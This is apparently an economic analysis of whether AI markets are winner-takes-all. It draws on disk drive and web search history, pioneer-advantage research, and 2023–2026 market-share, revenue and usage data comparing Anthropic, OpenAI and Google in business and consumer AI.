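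The timing of a challenge also mattered. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* finds that small firms brought their own innovations to market when a generation of drives was new, but licensed them to others once the generation matured. Leaders tended to keep their lead in mature generations.

The industry then consolidated from about a dozen global makers in 1996 to three in 2016, according to Igami and Uetake (2020) in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. The last large drop, from five to three, came in 2012, according to Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021) in *Mergers and innovation*. Industry experts told Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, that the firms that left between 2000 and 2010 were technological laggards. One of those firms was IBM, which sold its drive business to Hitachi nearly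 half a century after inventing the hard disk drive.

Three surviving firms of equal size would give a concentration index of 3,333, which is high but far below a monopoly's 10,000. Meanwhile, customers benefited greatly. According to Wu's figures, the average desktop drive grew from 14 to 792 gigabytes between early 2000 and late 2010 while its price fell from $94 to $46, so the price per gigabyte fell by more than 99 percent.

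### Web search: a late entrant takes nearly everything

WebCrawler and Lycos offered web search in 1994. AltaVista followed in December 1995 and became one of the most popular search engines of its day. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation built it partly to show off the company's fast machines.

Google started in September 1998, when the web search market already looked crowded. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, ranked a page by the links pointing to it and gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves widely linked. This made it harder for a page to reach the top of the results by repeating popular words. In 2000 the web portal Yahoo hired Google to answer its users' searches, which brought Google a large audience.

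AltaVista's sale prices show how quickly its position collapsed. In 1999, the investment company CMGI agreed to pay about $2.3 billion for most of the business. Four years later, the advertising company Overture agreed to buy AltaVista for about $140 million.

The best figures for specific years on what followed come from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google handled 80 percent of US search queries in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing was second with about 6 percent. The 2020 shares give a concentration index of about 8,000. On mobile devices, Google's share that year was almost 95 percent.

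Revenue was just as lopsided. Google took in more than $146 billion from search advertising in 2021. Bing took in less than $12 billion in 2022, which still made it a large business but was less than a twelfth of Google's total.

Better technology helped Google overtake its rivals, but it does not fully explain why Google stayed so far ahead. Google received nine times as many queries each day as all its rivals combined, and queries and clicks help a search engine improve. It also paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default. Bing had about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, compared with 6 percent overall. Some of that difference may be because people who prefer Bing are more likely to use Edge.

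Google's history shows that an early lead can be lost, but it is poor evidence against a winner-takes-all payoff. Several companies had started years before Google, and in 1998 nobody could have known that it would win, yet it eventually took nearly everything.

### How often pioneers fail

Two industries are too few to show what usually happens to the first company in a market. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from sewing machines to video games. They defined the market pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, and could trace the pioneer's results in 36 categories.

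Earlier research relied heavily on surveys of existing companies and put the average pioneer's market share at about 30 percent. Those surveys left out pioneers that had failed, and successful companies tend to remember themselves as first. In one of the main databases, 52 percent of firms described themselves as pioneers.

Golder and Tellis instead searched for articles and books written as each market was forming. These sources mention companies that later disappeared. They also correct false memories. For example, a 1959 *Business Week* article described Xerox as entering a field of about 30 office copier manufacturers, though Xerox is now often remembered as having created that market.

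Surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, but counting failed pioneers as zero lowered the average to 10 percent. Golder and Tellis compared the pioneers with "early leaders," the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly.

| | Market pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

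Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or 5 years in markets that began after the Second World War. Golder and Tellis attribute the leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it. The leaders' average market share was only 28 percent, so Google's outcome is unusual.

The study includes only products that became well established, so it misses pioneers whose markets never developed. That probably makes pioneering look safer than it is. But the study also measures market share rather than profit, and a pioneer that eventually failed may have made good money while it was the only seller.

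### How much of the value innovators keep

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates how much innovators keep of the value they create. For US businesses between 1948 and 2001, it compares the extra profit producers earned from innovation, beyond a normal return on their capital, with the total benefit of new technology to society, mostly in the form of lower costs. Nordhaus estimated that producers kept about 2.2 percent of that benefit.

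This figure is based on estimates that innovators capture about 7 percent of the benefit at first and that their extra profit then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals catch up. An invention that saves society 100 a year would bring its maker 7 in the first year and about 0.75 in the eleventh, when society would still be saving 100. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the analysis to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the benefit.

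The 2.2 percent figure is an average inferred from economy-wide data on productivity, prices and profits, so individual companies can do far better. It also does not show how producers divide that share among themselves, so one company could take all of it and the race would still be winner-takes-all for the competitors. But investors who confuse the value of a technology with the profit from selling it will overestimate the prize. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's work, suggests that this mistake may have contributed to the technology stock bubble of the late 1990s.

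### Why the inventor may not be the one who profits

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why the profit that producers do keep often goes to someone other than the inventor. To earn money, an invention needs complementary assets such as factories, distribution and customer service. If patents or secrecy make the invention hard to copy, its owner has time to build these assets or rent them on good terms. If copying is easy, the advantage passes to whoever already owns the assets that are hardest to obtain.

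Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training, maintenance and support, and General Electric already had a strong medical equipment business that could provide them. EMI lost its lead in the United States within about six years and left the scanner business soon afterwards.

Owners of complementary assets can also get a share of a winner's profits. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, about 18 percent of its search advertising revenue. The largest recipient was Apple, which did not need its own search engine to profit from the race. In AI, chip makers and cloud companies own such assets.

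### How far the comparison reaches

AI developers benefit from scale much as disk drive makers and search engines did, although it is less certain how much user data improves a general AI model. Fixed costs are much higher in AI. Google raised $25 million in its first large funding round in 1999, while OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in 2025. A late entrant can still copy techniques cheaply, but to overtake the leaders it probably needs a rich parent company or very patient investors. High costs can also push weaker firms into mergers or out of the market without leaving a single winner, as happened in disk drives.

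AI models also go out of date faster. Postwar pioneers in Golder and Tellis's sample led their markets for a median of five years, while the OECD found that AI developers typically stayed among the best performers at a given price for only a few months. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is based on sales and the second on test results. Still, *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often in categories where later products benefit most from newer technology. Pioneers also do worse where customers care most about quality and better where customers care about variety.

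Rapid improvement helps a challenger only if customers are willing to reconsider their supplier. A business that tests several models before buying can switch when a better one appears, but someone who uses whichever assistant comes with a phone may never compare it with others.

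## Business customers: how Anthropic overtook OpenAI

OpenAI had half of the business market for language models at the end of 2023, according to the *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025). Menlo's annual report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimates that two years later OpenAI's share had fallen to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 40 percent and Google's from 7 to 21 percent.

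Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Seven weeks after Menlo's annual report, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, published a survey in which OpenAI was still far ahead. The two firms asked different companies about different kinds of spending, so both could be roughly right about the customers they studied.

### Usage, spending and number of customers

Menlo's market shares cover models that companies use through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model. They leave out finished products such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

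Menlo also switched from measuring usage to estimating spending. In mid-2025 it asked 150 technical leaders what share of their AI work ran on each model, and gave larger companies more weight. Anthropic had 32 percent of usage, OpenAI 25 and Google 20. In November, Tully and colleagues asked 495 US decision-makers the same kind of question, but combined the answers with published financial results to estimate spending. Part of Anthropic's rise from 32 to 40 percent may therefore come from the new measure. Both reports start with OpenAI at 50 percent in 2023, so one of them probably compares usage with spending.

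The software company Vercel runs a gateway through which developers can use many AI models. In July 2026, Anthropic had 30 percent of the tokens on this gateway but 65.1 percent of the spending, according to Vercel figures reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. These shares imply that customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for its competitors' models, on average.

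Menlo's 2026 survey covered nearly 400 US executives whose companies together spend more than $4 billion on AI. According to *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the survey, Anthropic's share of API spending rose to 55 percent and OpenAI's rose to 31 percent, while Google's fell to 9 percent.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports an Andreessen Horowitz survey of executives at 100 companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI received about 56 percent of these companies' spending on models. Seventy-eight percent of the companies regularly used OpenAI's models, and 44 percent regularly used Anthropic's. The participants were not a random sample. The survey also left out start-ups that make AI coding tools, which use Anthropic's models heavily and are included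 in Menlo's estimates.

These executives expected little change in 2026, predicting 53 percent for OpenAI and about 18 percent each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

A third measure comes from Ramp, a US company that handles card payments and invoices for businesses and can see which AI suppliers they pay. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. This measure counts customers, so a business that spends $20 a month has the same weight as one that spends $20 million.

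Anthropic's share in Ramp's data had been about 8 percent a year earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic περνά μπροστά από την OpenAI στις δαπάνες επιχειρήσεων για AI* (2026). OpenAI's had been about 32 percent, almost the same as in April 2026, so Anthropic grew without shrinking OpenAI's share of businesses. Since only 50.6 percent of businesses paid for any AI, at least 16 percent must have paid both companies.

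By June, Anthropic's lead had widened slightly, with a share of 42.4 percent to OpenAI's 39.5, according to Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian. OpenAI's share was flat that month but 7 points higher than in April, so Ramp may have changed its method in between.

Anthropic took the lead in API usage by mid-2025 and in the number of paying US businesses in April 2026. It was still well behind among very large companies in January 2026.

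### Revenue and losses in 2026

Company accounts give a firmer picture of 2026. Anthropic had to publish its results before it could sell shares to the public, and it filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
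|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

OpenAI had about 37 percent of the two companies' combined revenue, and the growth rates imply about the same share in the previous quarter. These totals include revenue from consumers, among whom ChatGPT still leads. Even if all of OpenAI's $10 billion had come from businesses, Anthropic would still lead in business revenue unless about $7 billion of its total had come from consumers. That seems unlikely, because subscriptions of every kind brought in $789 million of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

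Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out employees' pay in shares and charges for matching their donations to charity. With those costs included, the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than long-term capacity. It spent $5 billion on such contracts in the quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

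On adjusted figures, OpenAI, in second place, spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, while Anthropic, the leader, spent about 85 cents. Each company decides what to leave out of its adjusted figures, but they are more comparable than OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss and Anthropic's $567 million, only one of which is adjusted.

Revenue is not fully comparable either. Anthropic reportedly records some cloud sales gross, while OpenAI records some net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $16, a developer that reports gross revenue records $100 as revenue and $16 as a cost, while one that reports net revenue records $84 as revenue and makes the same profit.

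This effect is easier to estimate for Anthropic. In 2025, 47 percent of its sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters calculations in the article carried by Business Standard. If the fees took the same share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, removing them would lower Anthropic's revenue by about $1.3 billion and raise OpenAI's share of the total from 37 to 39 percent. Recording all of OpenAI's cloud sales gross would also raise its share, by an amount that depends on how much the cloud companies sell and keep.

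Run rates are even harder to compare. Press reports put OpenAI's run rate for September at both $50 billion and $70 billion. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September. For the quarter to total $10 billion, July and August would then have to average $2.9 billion, which is plausible. A run rate of $70 billion means $5.8 billion in September and an average of only $2.1 billion in July and August, less than OpenAI's monthly average in the spring.

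The higher figure is therefore probably not September's recorded revenue times twelve. It might include the full price of sales that OpenAI records net, or annualize a few unusually busy days. Run rates have no standard definition, so the two reports may not contradict each other.

### Why Anthropic caught up

Anthropic was strongest in coding, the business use of AI that grew fastest. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $550 million on AI coding tools in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025. According to *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза*, Menlo's 2026 estimate was $34 billion, more than for any other type of AI application. In Menlo's surveys, Anthropic had 42 percent of the business market for coding models in July 2025 and 54 percent in December, while OpenAI had 21 percent both times.

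Anthropic's rise began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Coding start-ups such as Cursor let programmers choose among models from different developers, so Anthropic could win customers as soon as it released a better model, without first building its own coding product.

Anthropic also benefited from charging customers by use, which brought in about $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue. Later coding tools work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and use many more tokens than a person asking single questions. A customer that starts using agents can therefore multiply its spending without adding employees to its account.

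Leading in coding seems to have been worth more than leading in most other tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led most major evaluations when it came out in November 2025, but it trailed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Google's share of API spending then fell from 21 to 9 percent in a year. These figures may overstate Google's decline, since many businesses get its AI as part of larger software and cloud packages.

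Price does not explain how Anthropic got ahead, because its models were expensive. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, $12 from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $6 from xAI's Grok 4.5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). OpenAI charged $30 for its leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also offered another model at $6.

PitchBook, a financial data company, argues that the price per token is a poor guide to what a task costs, since an agent may fail and have to try again. Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens. A model that charges $25 per million tokens and succeeds 90 percent of the time costs about $28 per completed task, while one that charges $12 and succeeds 40 percent of the time costs $30. The model with the cheaper tokens also takes longer and leaves more failures for someone to find.

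Few customers changed suppliers. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 11 percent had done so in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 percent had not changed models. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier Menlo report in which companies most often named security and safety (46 percent), price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent) as their reasons for switching.

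Most of the shift in market share therefore probably came from new spending. Menlo estimated that businesses spent $3.5 billion on model APIs in 2024 and $12.5 billion in 2025, while OpenAI's share fell from 34 to 27 percent. Multiplying spending by market share suggests that OpenAI's API sales rose from about $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion in the year it lost first place, while Anthropic's rose from about $0.8 billion to $5 billion.

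### Are customers locked in?

If customers cannot easily leave, a company that gets ahead could stay ahead even when its rivals have better models. Anthropic's figures seem to support this at first. It reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This means that the customers it had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much.

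But high retention does not mean that customers can't leave, or even that most of them stayed. Suppose ten customers each spent $1 million last year. If five leave, four spend the same as before and one raises its spending to $86 million, retention is still 900 percent. In *Anthropic's S-1*, OnlyCFO likewise treats Anthropic's retention figure as a reminder to look at medians instead of averages.

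Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses in Ramp's data accounted for 80 percent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic (Freedom Bunker, *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending*, 2026). He also said that large customers rarely promise to spend more than usual, and that they get discounts when they do. If a handful of them moved their work to another provider, the ranking could change quickly.

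Other findings are better signs of lock-in than the retention figure. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spent at least $100,000 over the past year used both its platform for developers and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. Customers that rely on several products have more to replace if they switch. Wang and colleagues also conclude that switching costs are rising, partly because many of OpenAI's customers keep older models that still work well enough for them. This protects some of OpenAI's revenue, but Anthropic still overtook it.

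Anthropic also has to keep winning its customers with new models. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many customers can move to a new Claude model by changing little more than a setting, and a competitor's model may not be much harder to try. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81 percent of companies were using or testing at least three families of models. But a company with several suppliers may still give nearly all its work to one, as Demirer and colleagues found on OpenRouter.

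OpenAI's third quarter is further evidence that the market remained open. Its revenue rose by nearly 50 percent after a period of slower growth, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rise to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that the practical quality of Anthropic's models suffered for a time and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

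Both companies grew by about half, so these figures do not show customers returning from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand. A leader with too few chips leaves some customers to its rivals, even if those customers prefer its product.

OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September, according to Yeni Şafak. A company whose customers could not easily leave would have less reason to cut its prices. Lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. In Ramp's data, businesses used more tokens in August and September but spent hardly any more on them, which Kharazian attributes mainly to falling prices for the best models.

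### A new leader in a concentrated market

The business market stayed concentrated while its leader changed. Menlo's market shares for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give a minimum for the concentration index (HHI) in each year.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All others | Minimum index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 31% | 2,693 |
| 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 12% | 2,770 |
| 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 5% | 4,067 |

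The full index is higher because it also counts the other suppliers. In 2025 they could have added at most 144, if a single company had the entire remaining 12 percent. In 2023 they could have added as much as 961, so concentration may have fallen between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic was catching up. It clearly rose the following year, after Anthropic had taken the lead.

OpenAI's share of API spending rose by 4 percentage points that year and Anthropic's by 15, while Google's fell by 12 and the smaller suppliers' combined share fell by 7. Spending shifted toward OpenAI and Anthropic, and the smaller of the two still had more than half the share of the larger.

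The Information found even higher concentration in May 2026, when it calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic received 89 percent of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups, leaving 11 percent for the other 32. The index for this group is at least 3,960, however the two companies divide their share. That figure overstates how concentrated the whole AI market is, because the group leaves out Google, Microsoft and other large companies.

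Businesses also buy applications built on the models. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $19 billion on AI applications in 2025, compared with $12.5 billion on model APIs. By their estimate, start-ups received 63 percent of the application revenue, but Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's products led among large companies in both office assistants and coding tools. Microsoft can therefore make money from workplace AI without having the leading model, though it pays some of that money to the developers whose models it uses.

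### After Anthropic's listing: a "two-horse race"?

Anthropic went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The share sale and a private placement together raised $107 billion. In the *Fortune* opinion article *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) argues that the listing left Anthropic and Google as the only real contenders.

Pejic's argument is mainly about money. Better models require ever more computing power, and Anthropic can now raise funds for it on the stock market. Google can pay for it from its other businesses, and it also owns chips, data centers and many of the products through which people use AI. OpenAI has neither Anthropic's access to the stock market nor Google's resources, and it loses far more money than Anthropic. If it went public at a lower valuation than it has sought from private investors, it would raise less money and might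 appeal less to future investors.

OpenAI depends on investors continuing to cover losses of $10.9 billion a quarter. But its revenue grew about as fast as Anthropic's in the same quarter, and Menlo put its share of API spending at more than three times Google's. Pejic fairly objects that Menlo's figure misses the AI Google sells as part of its office software and cloud services, but this doesn't establish how much Google earns from AI that businesses would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

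The valuations suggest a smaller gap between first and second place than Pejic's title does. He puts OpenAI's latest target valuation in private fundraising at $1.25 trillion, about 83 percent of Anthropic's valuation at listing. OpenAI may not reach that target, and Pejic doubts that public investors would value the company nearly that highly. But half that amount would still be a very large reward for second place.

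Share prices are also an unreliable measure of who is winning. Anthropic's valuation at listing was a quarter below the $2 trillion that many had expected, but its shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 within a week. Part of the price reflects hopes for future products, including systems that would automate Anthropic's own research. Investors may expect Anthropic to gain a decisive lead, or only a large share of a growing market, and the price alone doesn't show which.

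## Chat assistants: ChatGPT's lead and Google's gains

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google followed four months later with Bard, which it renamed Gemini in 2024. In autumn 2026 ChatGPT was still the world's most popular chat assistant, with about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI has therefore led among consumers for almost four years, longer than it led among businesses. ChatGPT's market share has fallen, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the measure.

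### Web visits since 2025

The company Similarweb estimates visits to the assistants' websites. The table takes the company's figures for the two Januaries from Android Central's *Battle of Gen AI* (2026), those for the spring from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026), and those for October and September from Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026).

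| Share of web visits | ChatGPT | Gemini | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 86.7% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| October 2025 | 71.8% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| Spring 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.6% |
| September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 18.6% |

ChatGPT's share fell 30 percentage points in 20 months, and Gemini gained almost two thirds of that. Anthropic's Claude rose from 2.3 percent in October 2025 to 9.6 percent in September 2026, while the combined share of the smaller assistants fell. ChatGPT's share stopped falling after the spring and then rose slightly, although the rise could come from differences in how the two outlets compiled their figures.

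Based on these shares, the concentration index fell from about 7,600 in January 2025 to about 3,900 in September 2026. Meanwhile, the business market became more concentrated, and the two markets are now at roughly the same level.

### A smaller share of a larger market

A leader can gain users and still lose share if its rivals grow faster. Suppose an assistant has 80 million users in a market of 100 million, and a year later it has 120 million in a market of 200 million. Its share has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, although it has gained 40 million users.

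ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in early 2025 and 900 million a year later, according to *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking by Andreessen Horowitz (Moore, 2026). It then added about 300 million more by the autumn.

ChatGPT's share of the assistant market first fell below 50 percent in March 2026, according to the *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) from the data company Sensor Tower. Sensor Tower counts the people who use each assistant through its mobile app or website, a measure it calls "True Audience." By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 percent, Gemini 27.7 and Claude 10.3, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). ChatGPT then had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude about 245 million.

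Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. This suggests that Sensor Tower adds up the users of every assistant, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 50 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 67 percent even though nobody has left. Most people who use assistants could therefore still be using ChatGPT even if its share is below half.

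### Why the measures disagree

Graphite, a marketing agency, later put ChatGPT's share far above half, using Similarweb's estimates of web visits and app sessions for July to September 2026.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of app or website, end of May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits, September | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Web visits and app sessions, July to September | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |

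Web visits leave out phone apps, where most ChatGPT use takes place. ChatGPT had 5.9 billion web visits in September and about 61 billion sessions of all kinds, so web visits cover only about a tenth of its use. User counts don't measure how often people use an assistant, so a person who opens one once a month counts as much as a person who opens it every hour.

ChatGPT lost share even in Graphite's data. The six assistants in the study had 76 billion sessions in September, 37 percent more than a year earlier, while ChatGPT's sessions grew by 24 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026). These growth rates imply that ChatGPT's share fell from about 89 to 81 percent, while its monthly sessions rose by about 12 billion.

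Graphite's figure for Gemini looks too low. Without web visits, its data give ChatGPT more than 40 times as many app sessions as Gemini. In Moore's data for January, ChatGPT had 2.5 times as many mobile users as Gemini and each used it 2.2 times as often, which makes only 5.5 times as many sessions. Graphite may be missing people who open Gemini through Android. Its previous report probably undercounted searches in Google's Android app.

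Measured by time spent, ChatGPT's lead falls in between. ChatGPT's users averaged about 215 minutes a month, Claude's 120 and Gemini's 100, according to *State of AI 2026*, a Sensor Tower blog post (Huang, 2026). Multiplying these averages by the user counts for May gives ChatGPT about 71 percent of the time people spent on the three assistants, compared with 55 percent of their users. This is a rough estimate, but time is probably a better guide than user numbers to how much advertising an assistant can show.

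None of these measures fully covers assistants built into other products. Sensor Tower gave Meta AI less than 5 percent of the market, but Meta counted 1.2 billion monthly users in March 2026. Nearly all of them reached the assistant through Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger. Adding these users to Sensor Tower's total would lower ChatGPT's share to about a third, though many of them may only have tapped a button in an app they opened for another reason.

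### Why ChatGPT stayed ahead

ChatGPT was the first AI assistant much of the public had heard of. Many people never had a reason to look for another, and habit helped keep them using it. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), an earlier report from Andreessen Horowitz, found that 68 percent of ChatGPT's paying users were still subscribed after a year, compared with 57 percent of Gemini's. The gap was larger among free users.

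Stored conversations are another reason to stay with an assistant. One that remembers a user's job, family and earlier questions can give more useful answers, and switching would mean explaining all of this again. Moore expects switching to become even harder as people connect assistants to their calendars, email and other software. Developers may also build mainly for the assistant with the most users, which would be a network effect. In early 2026 ChatGPT had more than 85 apps for travel, shopping, food and similar uses, while Claude had almost none. But Moore works for an investor in OpenAI and offers little evidence that stored history keeps users from leaving.

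Some users left ChatGPT quickly when they had a reason. In early 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, while Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Huang reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about 200 percent above their average in the second week of March, and that many of these users appeared to switch to Claude. People downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT led again every day after that, but by less than before. Claude's share of US users rose from 4.4 to nearly 14 percent in the year to May.

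OpenAI also had to improve its product to keep its lead. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and paused several projects, including advertising, so that staff could make ChatGPT faster and more reliable. Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the visits that assistants send to other websites fell to 89.5 percent in April and recovered to 95.1 percent in August. BrightEdge, the marketing company that measured the share, attributes the recovery to the improvements. But Graphite put the share at only 60 percent in July, so BrightEdge's figures are a better guide to the direction of change than to the share itself.

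### Why Google gained

Google could offer Gemini to people who already used its products. Between March and May 2026, 461 million of ChatGPT's 494 million users in a Similarweb study (about 93 percent) also used Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top* (2026). Google can show these people Gemini in its search engine, the Chrome browser and Android phones, and many already have a Google account. Huang links Gemini's growth in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea to Android and Google's other services.

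Existing Google accounts also weaken the advantage ChatGPT gets from stored conversations. In January 2026, Google began letting Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. A person who has never used Gemini may have 15 years of email with Google, which could contain more information about them than a few months of chats with ChatGPT.

But Google had most of these advantages in January 2025, when Gemini had less than 6 percent of web visits. Gemini's share rose after Google improved it and gave more of it away. In March 2025, Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free four days after introducing it to paying users. Its image generator Nano Banana brought Gemini 10 million new users in its first week, and Gemini 3 followed in November. Distribution seems to have multiplied the effect of a good product but not to have been enough by itself. Microsoft's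 Copilot had only 1.5 percent of web visits in September 2026, although Microsoft builds it into Windows and Office. That figure doesn't count people who use Copilot inside those programs, but it provides no evidence that they seek it out elsewhere.

### How many people use several assistants

About 20 percent of people who use ChatGPT's website in a given week also use Gemini's that week, according to Moore. This figure leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT on a computer and Gemini on a phone, and the overlap across a month must be larger. Still, the figure suggests that most ChatGPT users do not regularly compare the two.

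People who use both assistants make up a larger share of Gemini's audience than of ChatGPT's, because Gemini's is smaller. ChatGPT's site had 2.7 times as much traffic as Gemini's and 1.3 times as many sessions per user, which implies about twice as many users. Roughly 40 percent of Gemini's web users would then also be using ChatGPT. Since many people use Gemini in addition to ChatGPT, OpenAI has lost fewer users to Google than the market shares suggest.

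An assistant can lose business without losing users. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes and Gemini about purchases still counts as a user of both, but Google gets the questions that advertisers would pay most to appear beside. Using two assistants is easy when both are free, but subscribing to two costs twice as much, so subscribers have a stronger reason to choose one.

### Turning users into money

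ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November 2026, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If they paid an average of $15 a month, they would bring in $4.5 billion a quarter, less than half of OpenAI's revenue. The actual average could be higher or lower because OpenAI sells several plans at different prices.

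ChatGPT's lead in subscriptions has shrunk faster than its lead in users. In January 2026, it had eight times as many paid subscribers in the United States as Claude and four times as many as Gemini. By the autumn it had three times as many as either, according to The Tribune's *Claude climbs to third spot on web*, which reports on Andreessen Horowitz's next ranking. ChatGPT's share of the three assistants' US subscribers therefore fell from about 73 to 60 percent. Part of Gemini's gain came when Google moved existing subscribers to a plan that includes AI, which raised Gemini's count without anyone choosing it over ChatGPT.

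Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT, but a larger share of them seem to pay. Sensor Tower estimated that 13 percent of Claude's users paid for a plan, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (2026). Claude had 245 million users, so about 32 million of them paid. If the two companies' figures are comparable, Claude had less than a quarter as many users as ChatGPT but nearly a third as many paying users.

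Only 4.5 percent of US consumers paid for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. The top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of all consumer spending on AI, much of it on tools for coding, office work and creative projects. A company that wins these heavy spenders can earn a lot without having the most popular assistant.

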